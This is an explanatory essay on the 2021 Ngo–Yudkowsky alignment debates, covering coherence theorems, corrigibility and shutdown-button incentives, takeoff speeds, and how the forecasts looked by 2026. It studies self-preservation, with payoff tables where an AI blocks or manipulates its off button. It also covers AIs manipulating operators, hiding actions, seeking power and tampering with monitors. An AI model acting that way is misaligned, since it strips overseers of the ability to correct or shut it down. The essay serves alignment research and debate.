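On 8 September, Ngo also suggested that training might get a planner to spend 99% of its time on the task and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan, perhaps by letting it output only a short, high-level description. Yudkowsky joked about a potion with a Good Part and a Bad Part. He did not think an AI would divide its thoughts that way, because a planner treats the people around it as one more part of the path to the outcome. He also thought 1%, which is a year out of a century's thinking, was far too much. He said that an AI that designs nanosystems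 and spends 1% of its thinking on how to kill its operators is lethal, and that the share would have to be so small that the AI never finished the thought.

Yudkowsky was not impressed by short outputs either. He said he could write a program that very safely printed "Hey Richard, go save the world!" He thought the relevant question was how hard the machine had to work to find the plan.

Ngo summarised this as a claim that "no training regime" could produce the 99-to-1 split, but Yudkowsky replied that he meant the training methods people would come up with first, in the short time before somebody else destroyed the world. Ngo also noted that people fall well short of ideal planners, in ways that depend on their culture, so the first AIs above human level might too. Yudkowsky thought that such quirks already begin to fade in people like Einstein and von Neumann, and that a pivotal act would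 take more ability than they had.

### What coherence theorems prove

Yudkowsky expected a capable mind's parts to work together because a mind whose parts work against each other wastes effort. In his example, an agent trades five apples for an item on Monday, trades the item for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trades the oranges for four apples. It makes every trade willingly but ends up with one apple fewer. If it keeps repeating the cycle, it will eventually have only four apples, too few to trade for the item again.

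He argued that penalising this kind of waste in training makes the small parts of a mind fit together until the whole behaves roughly as if it were maximising expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. He said many mathematical results point to expected utility and none point to a rival. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known result in the 1940s. If an agent's preferences between gambles meet four conditions, its choices maximise the expected value of some utility function. One condition is transitivity, which rules out preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Another is completeness, which means that for any two options the agent either prefers one or values them equally.

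Such a theorem does not establish what the agent values, or that a trained AI will meet the conditions. Shah had also argued, in his 2018 essay *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, that coherence alone does not make an agent pursue goals in the world. A robot that only twitches is perfectly coherent, because one can write a utility function that assigns one to exactly those twitches and zero to everything else.

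On 8 September, Yudkowsky answered an imaginary listener that a system whose plans did not aim at any outcome would just lie on the ground twitching. Nobody would build such a system to save the world. This answer assumes that the AI does difficult things in its surroundings, a premise the theorems lack. Soares spelled out the premise in notes of 12 September. He wrote that a plan works to the extent that its steps do not undo each other, and that generic training tends to push systems towards such plans, although someone with enough mastery could design a mind that always stumbled in one chosen respect. He agreed that the theorems do not specify which goal a coherent plan will serve. This version of the argument depends mostly on a prediction about training, which the mathematics supports only loosely.

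When Ngo and Yudkowsky met again on 14 September, Ngo asked about an agent that passes up money out of honour. Yudkowsky saw two possibilities. Either honour helps the agent reach some outcome, or selection for outcomes would not have produced it. Ngo replied that people often do not see such scruples as a means to anything, yet evolution produced them. Yudkowsky said that people need not understand what a motive is for, any more than they need to know why 2 + 2 = 4 before they count sheep. It is hard to think of a motive that could count against this account, which may be why Ngo complained in November that he could not tell whether consequentialism was a sharp concept or an evocative metaphor. (They also argued over whether expected utility had earned trust through its predictions.)

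The philosopher Elliott Thornley attacked the mathematics more directly in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023). He argued that no theorem shows that an agent must maximise expected utility or else choose options it considers worse than others available, because the arguments assume completeness. An agent might have no preference between an apple and an orange, and still have none when a coin is added to the apple. It might then swap the apple and coin for the orange, and the orange for an apple alone, losing the coin. But it can avoid this by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down, so after giving up the apple and coin, it would keep the orange.

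John Wentworth, who had also commented on the first log, replied with David Lorell in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). They described an agent with gaps in its preferences as a committee in which each member has a veto. The members could often all do better on average by agreeing beforehand to gambles that sometimes favour one member and sometimes another, and such agreements would tend to fill the gaps. This gave a reason why a capable agent might close the gaps even though, as Thornley showed, they need not cause a certain loss.

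### Obedience as a goal

None of this rules out a coherent AI whose goal is to do as people say. On 5 September Ngo said that obedience seemed to him as plausible a goal for a mind as making paperclips. He expected that if developers trained an agent on a lot of data that rewarded obedience, its drive to obey would become about as strong as people's survival instinct, which he considered imperfect but a good start.

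Yudkowsky asked whether Ngo meant an instinct for obedience as strong as the human instinct to maximise inclusive genetic fitness. People have no such instinct, though evolution selected only for fitness. It instead gave them drives that correlated with fitness in their ancestors' environment, and Yudkowsky expected intensive training on obedience to produce similar proxies. Ngo objected that those ancestors could not have understood genetic fitness, so evolution could hardly have made it their goal. He added that the proxy for obedience he had seen discussed most was doing whatever earns a high rating from the human instead of what the human wants.

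Yudkowsky also thought that a goal such as making paperclips would be easier to instil than rules about conduct, even if training could plant simple goals perfectly. A goal about outcomes can be short because the planner observes the situation and works out what to do, whereas rules have to anticipate the complications. In his view, this is why a book of regulations is much more unwieldy than a hunter-gatherer, and why a really effective one would need an unmanageable number of entries. Jaan Tallinn defended bureaucrats, writing that people prefer those around them to follow rules because rule-followers are easier to predict and trust, and that they willingly accept less competence in return.

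A reader of the published log asked why good values wouldn't carry over from easy problems to hard ones if competence does. Wentworth answered that values might also have a fairly simple core, but that an AI would learn competence from almost any demanding long-term reward and the right values from very few. Soares similarly told Shah that every problem an AI trains on rewards effective thinking, but that what people want is not contained in the problems. This seems too simple for language models. As Shah said, a great many human values are implicit in internet text, and training on human feedback is not far from them.

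### The laser and the off switch

In the notes of 12 September, Soares compared a plan that works to a laser beam that has to hit a small, distant target. The plan must refocus the beam if there is fog in the way and redirect it if there are mirrors. Shutting the AI down is like scattering the beam, and changing its goal is like putting up a mirror. So people want a plan that corrects for every disturbance except the ones they cause on purpose. Yudkowsky replied "GOOD ANALOGY". He thought corrigibility was "moderately strongly contrary" to powerful planning, partly because of workshops where a roomful of people had spent days failing to design a system that accepted shutdown without also steering people into shutting it down.

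MIRI had set out the problem in *Corrigibility* (2015), by Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong. They wanted an agent that shuts down when people press a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, passes these properties on to any machine it builds, and otherwise does its job. The natural approach is to reward the agent for being shut down, but it is surprisingly hard to choose the right reward.

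Suppose a factory AI values a full day's running at 100 paperclips. Its operators have an even chance of pressing the button in the morning, before it has made anything. Blocking the button costs the AI one paperclip, and so does tricking somebody into pressing it. Its expected payoffs are then:

| Payoff for shutdown | Leave the button alone | Block the button | Get it pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
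| 0 (too low) | 50 | 99 | −1 |
| 150 (too high) | 125 | 99 | 149 |
| 100 (equal) | 100 | 99 | 99 |

With the low shutdown payoff, the AI blocks the button, and with the high one, it gets itself shut down. It leaves the button alone only when the two payoffs match, and that match is easily lost. If the AI finds a way to make 120 paperclips a day, a shutdown payoff of 100 is too low again, and blocking the button (119) beats leaving it alone (110).

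Armstrong's remedy was to keep adjusting the payoff so that a shut-down agent always receives exactly what it would have expected from carrying on. This removes the motive to interfere but has odd effects. Suppose the AI is offered a bet that wins one paperclip if nobody presses the button and loses a thousand if somebody does. It will accept however likely the press is, because the adjustment covers the loss. It also won't give up even one paperclip to repair the button's frayed wiring, because it expects to do equally well with a dead button. Soares told Shah that MIRI had wanted to show that the conflict between corrigibility and effective planning was only superficial, but had failed.

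Shah suggested that an AI could instead be unsure what people want and learn it from their behaviour, an approach called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Early on, such an AI would ask questions and avoid irreversible steps. Yudkowsky replied that it would stop listening once it had learned enough. That would be fine if it had learned correctly, but nobody knew how to guarantee this, and corrigibility was meant for the case where the designers had made a mistake. Shah agreed that such an AI would not let people shut it down, and realised that he had been using "corrigibility" in a different sense.

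The most developed recent proposal is Thornley's, in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), which uses the gaps in preferences that he had defended against the coherence theorems. He would train an agent to have preferences only between futures that last equally long before shutdown. Suppose the factory AI will have made 10 paperclips if people stop it at noon and 100 if it runs until evening, and blocking the shutdown button would mean making one fewer. If the chance of being stopped at noon is even, an ordinary maximiser expects 55 paperclips if it leaves the button alone and 99 if it blocks it, so it blocks it. Thornley's agent compares 10 with 9 for days that end at noon, and 100 with 99 for days that end in the evening. Blocking is worse in both cases, so the agent leaves the button alone, though it still prefers more paperclips to fewer.

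Thornley and colleagues had already tried the training method on small simulated agents in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2024). The agents collected coins on a grid and could press a button to delay their shutdown. The reward for coins shrank each time an agent repeated a recently chosen run length, and the agents learned to collect coins well while varying the length at random. This method improves on a payoff that has to be exactly right. But the agent still has no reason to use resources to repair a broken shutdown button, and it could do harm before anyone pressed a working one. Yudkowsky complained in 2021 that published solutions tended to work only because the agents were too weak to plan around them, and an experiment with grid agents doesn't address that complaint. If Wentworth and Lorell are right, a more capable agent might also fill in the gaps in its preferences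 that keep it safe.

### How others judged the argument

The blogger Scott Alexander (2022), in *Practically-a-book review*, wrote that he had once been convinced by an older argument for building tools instead of agents, but that Yudkowsky's reply changed his mind. He imagined a text predictor like GPT-3 but infinitely good. Asked to complete a paper that solves alignment, it would write the solution. Asked to continue a story about what a malevolent superintelligence did in our present situation, it would get every step right, so it must contain an accurate model of such an agent. The predictor would lack only a connection between that model and its own behaviour. Alexander thought this less bad than many situations, since the predictor is not trying to make the connection. The fear, as he understood it, was that training might make the connection by accident if acting like the agent earned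 more reward. Yudkowsky's "one line" could therefore arise without a careless user.

In his newsletter that month, Shah (2022) agreed that reasoning towards outcomes was a major source of danger and that plans with a large impact required it, but he was more optimistic than Yudkowsky. He argued that imperfect measures could raise the level of intelligence at which disaster struck. He also argued that a system that only states plans could cause extinction only if the plans were too complicated for the people carrying them out to notice where they led. He saw a real chance that an AI would end up with good enough goals without much effort, and he expected some coordination to avoid the riskiest projects.

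Yudkowsky's confidence puzzled Shah more than the individual steps of the argument did. Shah could usually agree that guaranteeing safety would require solving a given problem, but not that everyone would almost certainly die if it went unsolved. Yudkowsky answered by comparing the problem to building a rocket. The forces in a rocket are large compared with the strength of its materials, so it explodes unless engineers get everything right, and their mistakes rarely make it safer. The comparison gives a fair reason to expect early failures, but rocket engineers survive theirs and go on to build rockets that work, so it supports near-certain doom only if the first serious failure is also the last. Shah suspected that this was the real disagreement, and asked whether tests on weaker systems would reveal almost nothing about stronger ones. Yudkowsky said early failures do teach something, but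 might show only that the problem is harder than people had hoped.

Ngo went on to make his own case for the danger in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, which he first published alone in 2022 and later revised with Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann. Their argument is based on how developers train neural networks and does not need coherence theorems. In their sense, a network has a goal if it represents possible outcomes internally and picks actions that favour some of them. They argue that a network that understands its own situation may learn to exploit mistakes in how people reward it, may form goals that carry over to situations outside its training, and may then seek power to pursue them, while behaving well as long as that serves its goals. Their conclusion is close to Yudkowsky's, but they replace the idea Ngo had found too vague with claims that researchers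 can test.

### What would test the argument

Yudkowsky's comparison with evolution implies that, as training goes on, a model should increasingly do whatever earns a high rating, the stand-in for obedience that Ngo had named, even when its users want something else. Researchers could look for this by comparing early and late versions of the same model. Finding it would support his account of how training shapes goals, but it would fall far short of showing that the model plans to take over.

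To test for resistance to correction, they would have to see what a model does when people try to change its goals. Resistance would be a concern even in a model that protected goals its developers wanted, because a model that guards its goals against change will also guard mistaken ones, just as Soares's laser corrects for every mirror, whoever put it there.

Even an apparent case of resistance could be hard to interpret. If an agent weakened the system that monitors it while carrying out a routine task, this would fit Yudkowsky's argument quite well, because a planner that removes whatever obstructs its task could remove oversight without any wish to survive. It would also fit a more mundane explanation, that the agent misjudged what it was allowed to do.

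Compliance is also hard to interpret. People routinely stop, retrain and replace models that can do a day's skilled work. Soares had given Shah three reasons why a young, weak AI might accept correction: it might be corrigible, it might already have good goals, or it might have other goals and calculate that resisting would serve them worse than complying. These models' compliance fits all three. Yudkowsky had also told Shah that developers would probably see warning signs and learn to remove them without fixing the cause. To test for this, researchers would have to check whether a model that has stopped tampering with one monitor also leaves a second monitor alone, when the second was absent from training and the model believes nobody is checking it.

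## How fast capabilities would grow, and how far to trust a theory of intelligence

Nobody could run tests like these in 2021, so Ngo looked at Yudkowsky's record instead. He opened their 14 September conversation with a 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson about how quickly AI would advance. Yudkowsky had emphasized recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design, becomes a better designer, and repeats the process until it is far more capable than people. Hanson expected slower growth because he thought AI would have to learn each field separately.

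Ngo thought Yudkowsky had made the same mistake about self-improvement and consequentialism. In his summary of the session, *3rd discussion*, he wrote that Yudkowsky had both times concentrated on one powerful abstraction and neglected how messy such abstractions become in the real world. Yudkowsky had therefore predicted that each would jump from a little to a great deal, with hardly any time for people to learn and prepare. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had since produced capable AI without any self-improving loop.

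### The Law of Earlier Failure

Yudkowsky agreed that he had missed something in 2008, but he didn't blame messiness. He compared his mistake to what he called the Law of Earlier Failure, which is that people imagine failing at the interesting part of a problem but usually fail earlier, for some boring reason. For example, a start-up worries about serving a million users, then collapses because it can't hire enough programmers to build the app, even though its ideas about serving those users may have been sound.

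Similarly, Yudkowsky had used self-improvement as his strongest argument against Hanson. He had overlooked the more mundane possibility that Hanson was wrong because developers could put huge amounts of computing power into fairly simple systems and find that they generalised. He said on 5 September that Hanson had not thought anything like GPT-3 should exist, and that GPT-3 was simpler and more general than even his own side of the debate had suggested.

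Yudkowsky concluded that he had made a correct argument about the wrong subject. Ngo replied that, besides a correct argument, a forecast needs the premise that nothing else will break the abstraction "or render it much less relevant", and in 2008 that premise had been false. The argument from consequentialism to extinction relied on the same premise, so anyone who expected another surprise before AGI should trust that argument less, even without knowing what the surprise would be.

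Yudkowsky accepted the point about the premise and said people should learn to state such premises aloud. He thought another revolution before AGI was quite possible, but he had already allowed for this by telling people to prepare for an unexpected "miracle". He asked why Ngo suspected the surprise would come in this particular place. He compared counting on a revolution with just the right benefits to hoping to win the lottery because the first ball was a 37.

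Ngo had taken "miracle" to mean an event of negligible probability, and was surprised that anyone would plan for one. Yudkowsky said he meant something more likely. When pressed for a number, he put the chance of a miracle saving humanity below 10%, largely because people seemed unprepared to take advantage of one.

Yudkowsky also thought Ngo had misread his 2008 argument. He had claimed that self-improvement would take an AGI much further once it was capable enough, not that it would bring AI to human level. Deep learning had not tested that claim, and he still believed that a sufficiently smart AGI outside human control would "FOOM", his word for explosive self-improvement.

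Ngo was right about the missing premise, but the precedent of deep learning is less comforting than he suggested. Deep learning made AI more general than either debater had expected, and the next surprise could also bring the danger closer. However, deep learning did give people a period to study increasingly capable AI before it became dangerous, which Ngo had accused Yudkowsky of leaving out.

### What expected utility had predicted

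Ngo then asked what evidence supported expected utility theory, which Yudkowsky used to describe how capable minds choose, and wondered whether its successes in economics counted for much. Yudkowsky thought the Apollo programme was much deeper evidence, because evolution had selected people for life on the savannah and they had also gone to the Moon.

Ngo wanted predictions that the theory had made in advance. Yudkowsky replied that there were few, because its deep predictions coincide with shallow ones that people had already made. For example, evolutionary psychology predicts that people will enjoy sex. Nothing about minds in general requires this, and animals could instead have evolved to want to roll down hills, but a sceptic would call the prediction common sense. Similarly, expected utility predicts that people want some things more than others, think some outcomes likelier than others,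 and combine the two when they choose. If a regulation stops someone from making money one way, the theory predicts that they will look for another.

Ngo answered that people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits facts they already know. He thought predictions that could fail were almost the only reliable protection against this. Yudkowsky replied that there are only two major examples of general optimisation, natural selection and humans, and that people had already seen what both could do. He said anyone who refused to reason from them would still be relying on an unstated theory. He would have loved to have a theory with detailed predictions confirmed by experiment, but implied that this was too much to hope for. Without one, he was less confident about AI risk than he would have been about a question of thermodynamics, where he would simply have said that the machine was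 impossible.

Ngo and Yudkowsky were partly arguing about different things. Yudkowsky was defending the theory, while Ngo wanted to know whether Yudkowsky was applying it correctly. Hardly anyone doubts that people want things and act on what they expect. It is doubtful whether this implies that the first AI able to change the world will plan coherently enough to be lethal, and everyday behaviour can't test that inference. But Yudkowsky was right that known facts can support a theory. He was also right that Ngo demanded advance predictions unevenly, and later that day he asked why Ngo had not demanded them from an essay that argued for gradual progress.

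Ngo offered the central limit theorem as an example of what he wanted, because he counted its applications as novel predictions of probability theory. The theorem is, roughly, that averages of many independent measurements tend to follow a bell curve. Yudkowsky said that he could then likewise claim as predictions all the algorithms that use expected utility, such as those for deciding when to stop searching and accept an offer. He thought this would be too easy, and irrelevant to what goes on inside an AGI.

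John Wentworth gave a better example in the comments on the published log. A bacterium that can turn substance A into B, and B back into A, should not waste energy by doing both at once. Wentworth extended this to all of a cell's chemistry, predicting that one could assign every substance a value such that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients have a higher value than its products. He had not seen anyone test this, and he expected exceptions where the cell was doing something useful that biologists had not noticed. If they looked for such a use and found none, he would count that heavily against the theory. This is the kind of prediction Ngo had asked for, though finding that cells avoid wasting energy would be weak evidence about what training does to a neural network.

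### Two pictures of the years before superintelligence

Yudkowsky said on 5 September that he did not expect the world to stay long in a "weirdly ~human AGI" phase before someone could scale an AGI up to destroy it. He guessed "less than 5 years", but added that he might be surprised, because this was less solidly determined than some other things.

Yudkowsky also expected the economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until the moment when everybody "falls over dead in 3 seconds". On 14 September, at Ngo's request, he responded to *Takeoff Speeds*, a 2018 essay by Paul Christiano, who had led work on alignment at OpenAI. Christiano argued that merely very powerful AI would transform the world before incredibly powerful AI arrived. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period, which takes growth of about 19% a year, before it first doubled within a single year.

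Yudkowsky argued that smooth progress in AI technology could produce a sudden change in the world. He accepted that powerful systems have weaker predecessors, but denied that the predecessors must have nearly as much effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, for example, there was one that almost did. Chimpanzees, he said, have at least 95% of the "brain tech" that people have, but less than 10% of the impact. Similarly, an AI that could hide only 95% of what it was doing would wait because it might be caught, while one that was sure it could hide everything could act.

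Yudkowsky also expected regulation to keep AI from changing the economy much before a sudden takeoff. He said people could already design a vaccine in a day and build houses cheaply, but rules and approvals held them back, so smarter AI would not raise output much. Entrepreneurs would take easier profits elsewhere. Nanomachines that consumed the biosphere, by contrast, would not need regulatory approval. Ngo agreed that regulation was a huge problem but doubted that it was severe enough to have this effect, though he admitted that he had no strong argument for this yet.

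Ngo expected useful AI to come well before dangerous AI, and had asked Yudkowsky to imagine a world that had seen a century's worth of change in a decade, with people ten times richer. When they returned to the subject on 4 October, Ngo gave a general reason to expect gradual change: people would do whatever AI could not yet do, so a system that gained one more ability would take over one more part of the work rather than suddenly transform all of it. He thought culture had made such a sharp difference to early humans because they had no cleverer species to learn it from.

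Yudkowsky replied that his own model included something like this, as a reason to expect little growth. He expected companies to build industries that were "mostly human plus one thing" and be content with the profits. Both men could be right about this stage. But human help matters only while AI depends on it, so Ngo's argument provides little reassurance about what happens when a system can do the whole job.

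Carl Shulman, commenting in the margin of Ngo's write-up, had pointed out another possible source of sudden gains. A long chain of reasoning fails if any step is wrong, so a small improvement in reliability can matter a great deal. For example, an AI that makes a mistake in 1% of steps gets through 100 steps without error about 37% of the time, while one that makes a mistake in 0.1% of steps succeeds about 90% of the time.

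The same write-up included Ngo's more specific reason for expecting a long wait. He thought most of the danger came from agents that developers reward for reaching long-term goals in rich environments. He considered such training far off because real-world feedback is slow and realistic artificial environments are hard to build. Yudkowsky agreed that "we've got years, plural", but did not think building environments would cause delays, since setting a hard problem takes less effort than solving one.

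On 14 September Ngo had asked for the least impressive thing that Yudkowsky strongly expected not to see before the end. Yudkowsky chose the task of getting an AI to build a tiny machine or biological system that can make two strawberries, identical at the level of cells but not molecules, and put them on a plate. He said this amounts to inventing a whole branch of engineering in a field where detailed simulations take too much computing for anyone to run many of them. He thought there might be a safe way to do it, but expected a dangerous system to be able to do it first. Ngo thought this was a reasonable bar.

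### The forecasts in late 2026

Yudkowsky was much more confident in some of these forecasts than in others. On 5 September he said it would not surprise him "in the least" if the world ended before self-driving cars were sold on the mass market. Nine days later he went further and said, "I expect AGI to kill everyone before self-driving cars are commercialized". He returned to the log on 14 November, called that sentence incautious, and suggested replacing "expect" with "would very tentatively guess that".

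Even the tentative version was wrong if paid rides count. Waymo, a sister company of Google, had opened a driverless taxi service to the public around Phoenix in October 2020, and by April 2025 it was selling more than 250,000 rides a week. Sales of self-driving cars to private owners have been slower, and the features that carmakers sold in 2025 still generally required a person ready to take over. Yudkowsky had said that limited AI might learn to drive well before AGI, so the taxis do not contradict his wider view.

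He did better with AI companions. When asked for a science-fiction scenario, he said he would not be surprised by online anime companions that held "impressively humanlike conversations", because nobody would need a large company or a regulator's approval to release them. On 4 October 2021 he added that such products were hard to regulate, and imagined $36 billion in profits from them. In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI released Ani, an anime-style companion. California has since passed a law on companion chatbots. Character.AI, a companion service once valued at over a billion dollars, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

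His expectation about growth has held so far. The International Monetary Fund put world growth at a little over 3% in both 2024 and 2025, a rate that doubles output in about 22 years. AI has affected these figures partly through companies' spending to build it. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American growth in the first half of 2025. Output per hour in the United States grew faster in 2024 and 2025 than in the 2010s, but no faster than in the late 1990s. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37% of the companies surveyed reported any effect of AI on operating profit, a share that had not risen.

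This is evidence against Ngo's rich decade starting early, though it doesn't rule out a later start. It also doesn't show that regulation is the cause. Rules restrict building and medicine, but most companies can use AI for office work without seeking permission. If their profits have barely changed, slow adoption and unreliable systems may matter more than regulation.

Yudkowsky had said in the session that he was not confident the world would skip a period in which AI greatly raised output. In his second correction of 14 November, he wrote that this understated his confidence, and that he would be "very pleasantly surprised" by five years of such systems in actual use. He said no single principle ruled it out, but several ordinary things would have to go differently from what he expected. As of late 2026, he has not had that surprise.

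His guess that AI would spend less than five years near human level is harder to check, because he did not say when that period would start. If it started with GPT-4 in 2023, the five years have not yet passed. His firmest forecast, about the strawberries, is also untested because nobody has made them. An AI that made them and left the world intact would show that he was wrong.

Recursive self-improvement is no longer entirely hypothetical, since AI companies use their models to write code for building the next ones. But people still do part of the research.

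The loop that Yudkowsky described in 2008 therefore still depends on people. This supports Ngo's expectation of substantial progress before self-improvement takes over. It doesn't show what would happen if models learned to do the work that people still do, and METR's measurements of the tasks models can complete suggest that models are improving quickly.

### How they left it

Towards the end of the session on 14 September, Soares tried to summarise the disagreement between Ngo and Yudkowsky. He thought Yudkowsky could accept a large rise in output, but seemed confident that humanity would either skip the "half-capable" window between systems that memorise shallow patterns and systems that plan dangerously well, or pass through it quickly. Much of Ngo's hope rested on that window, because people could learn practical alignment at the start of it and perhaps save the world halfway through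 with AI that was not yet dangerous. Yudkowsky was reluctant to accept even this much certainty, saying that a slow passage was "allowed" and that he would have no right to complain if it happened.

Ngo said at the end that he had not changed his mind much yet, but expected to after thinking the arguments over. He was surprised by how much had depended on takeoff speed. Yudkowsky wanted at least one more session focused on concrete details, and was a little surprised at how badly he had kept to them himself.

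Eleven days later, in the write-up where he raised his estimate of AI risk, Ngo also said he found Yudkowsky's arguments about consequentialism "less convincing than I expected". He described his views as unsettled.

The argument over evidence continued after MIRI published the logs, and *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022) begins with extracts from it. Yudkowsky wrote that Ngo was judging probability theory as if it were Newton's theory of gravity, which had predicted Neptune. With calculus, he argued, people ask how anyone knows that the planets behave as a particular calculation says, not whether calculus has produced something valuable. He thought Ngo should likewise ask how anyone knows that real minds come close to the abstraction.

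Ngo replied that he first had to know whether the abstraction made sense. When Yudkowsky told him that consequentialism predicted something, Ngo felt much as he would if the investor George Soros told him that "reflexivity", Soros's theory of markets, predicted it. He would have preferred a full explanation, and had asked for advance predictions only because a full explanation was so hard to give. He thought calculus was safe from this kind of confusion because its use in mechanics is so clearly defined, but that evolution was less safe because people easily misapply it to culture.

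Yudkowsky had a similar complaint about the optimists, telling Shah on 6 November that they kept their plans too abstract for anyone to see the contradictions. For example, they might picture a helpful AGI handing over complete recipes for nanotechnology when asked how powerful it would be, but giving a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it would be.

Ngo later wrote that he understood consequentialism well enough to invent an analogy about as good as Soares's laser analogy. He still could not tell whether Yudkowsky found the idea more compelling than he did because Yudkowsky understood its details better, or because they had different instincts about how far to trust high-level abstractions. He thought more debate would probably run into the same disagreement, and that it would be more useful for people to immerse themselves in Yudkowsky's view deeply enough to rederive its conclusions.
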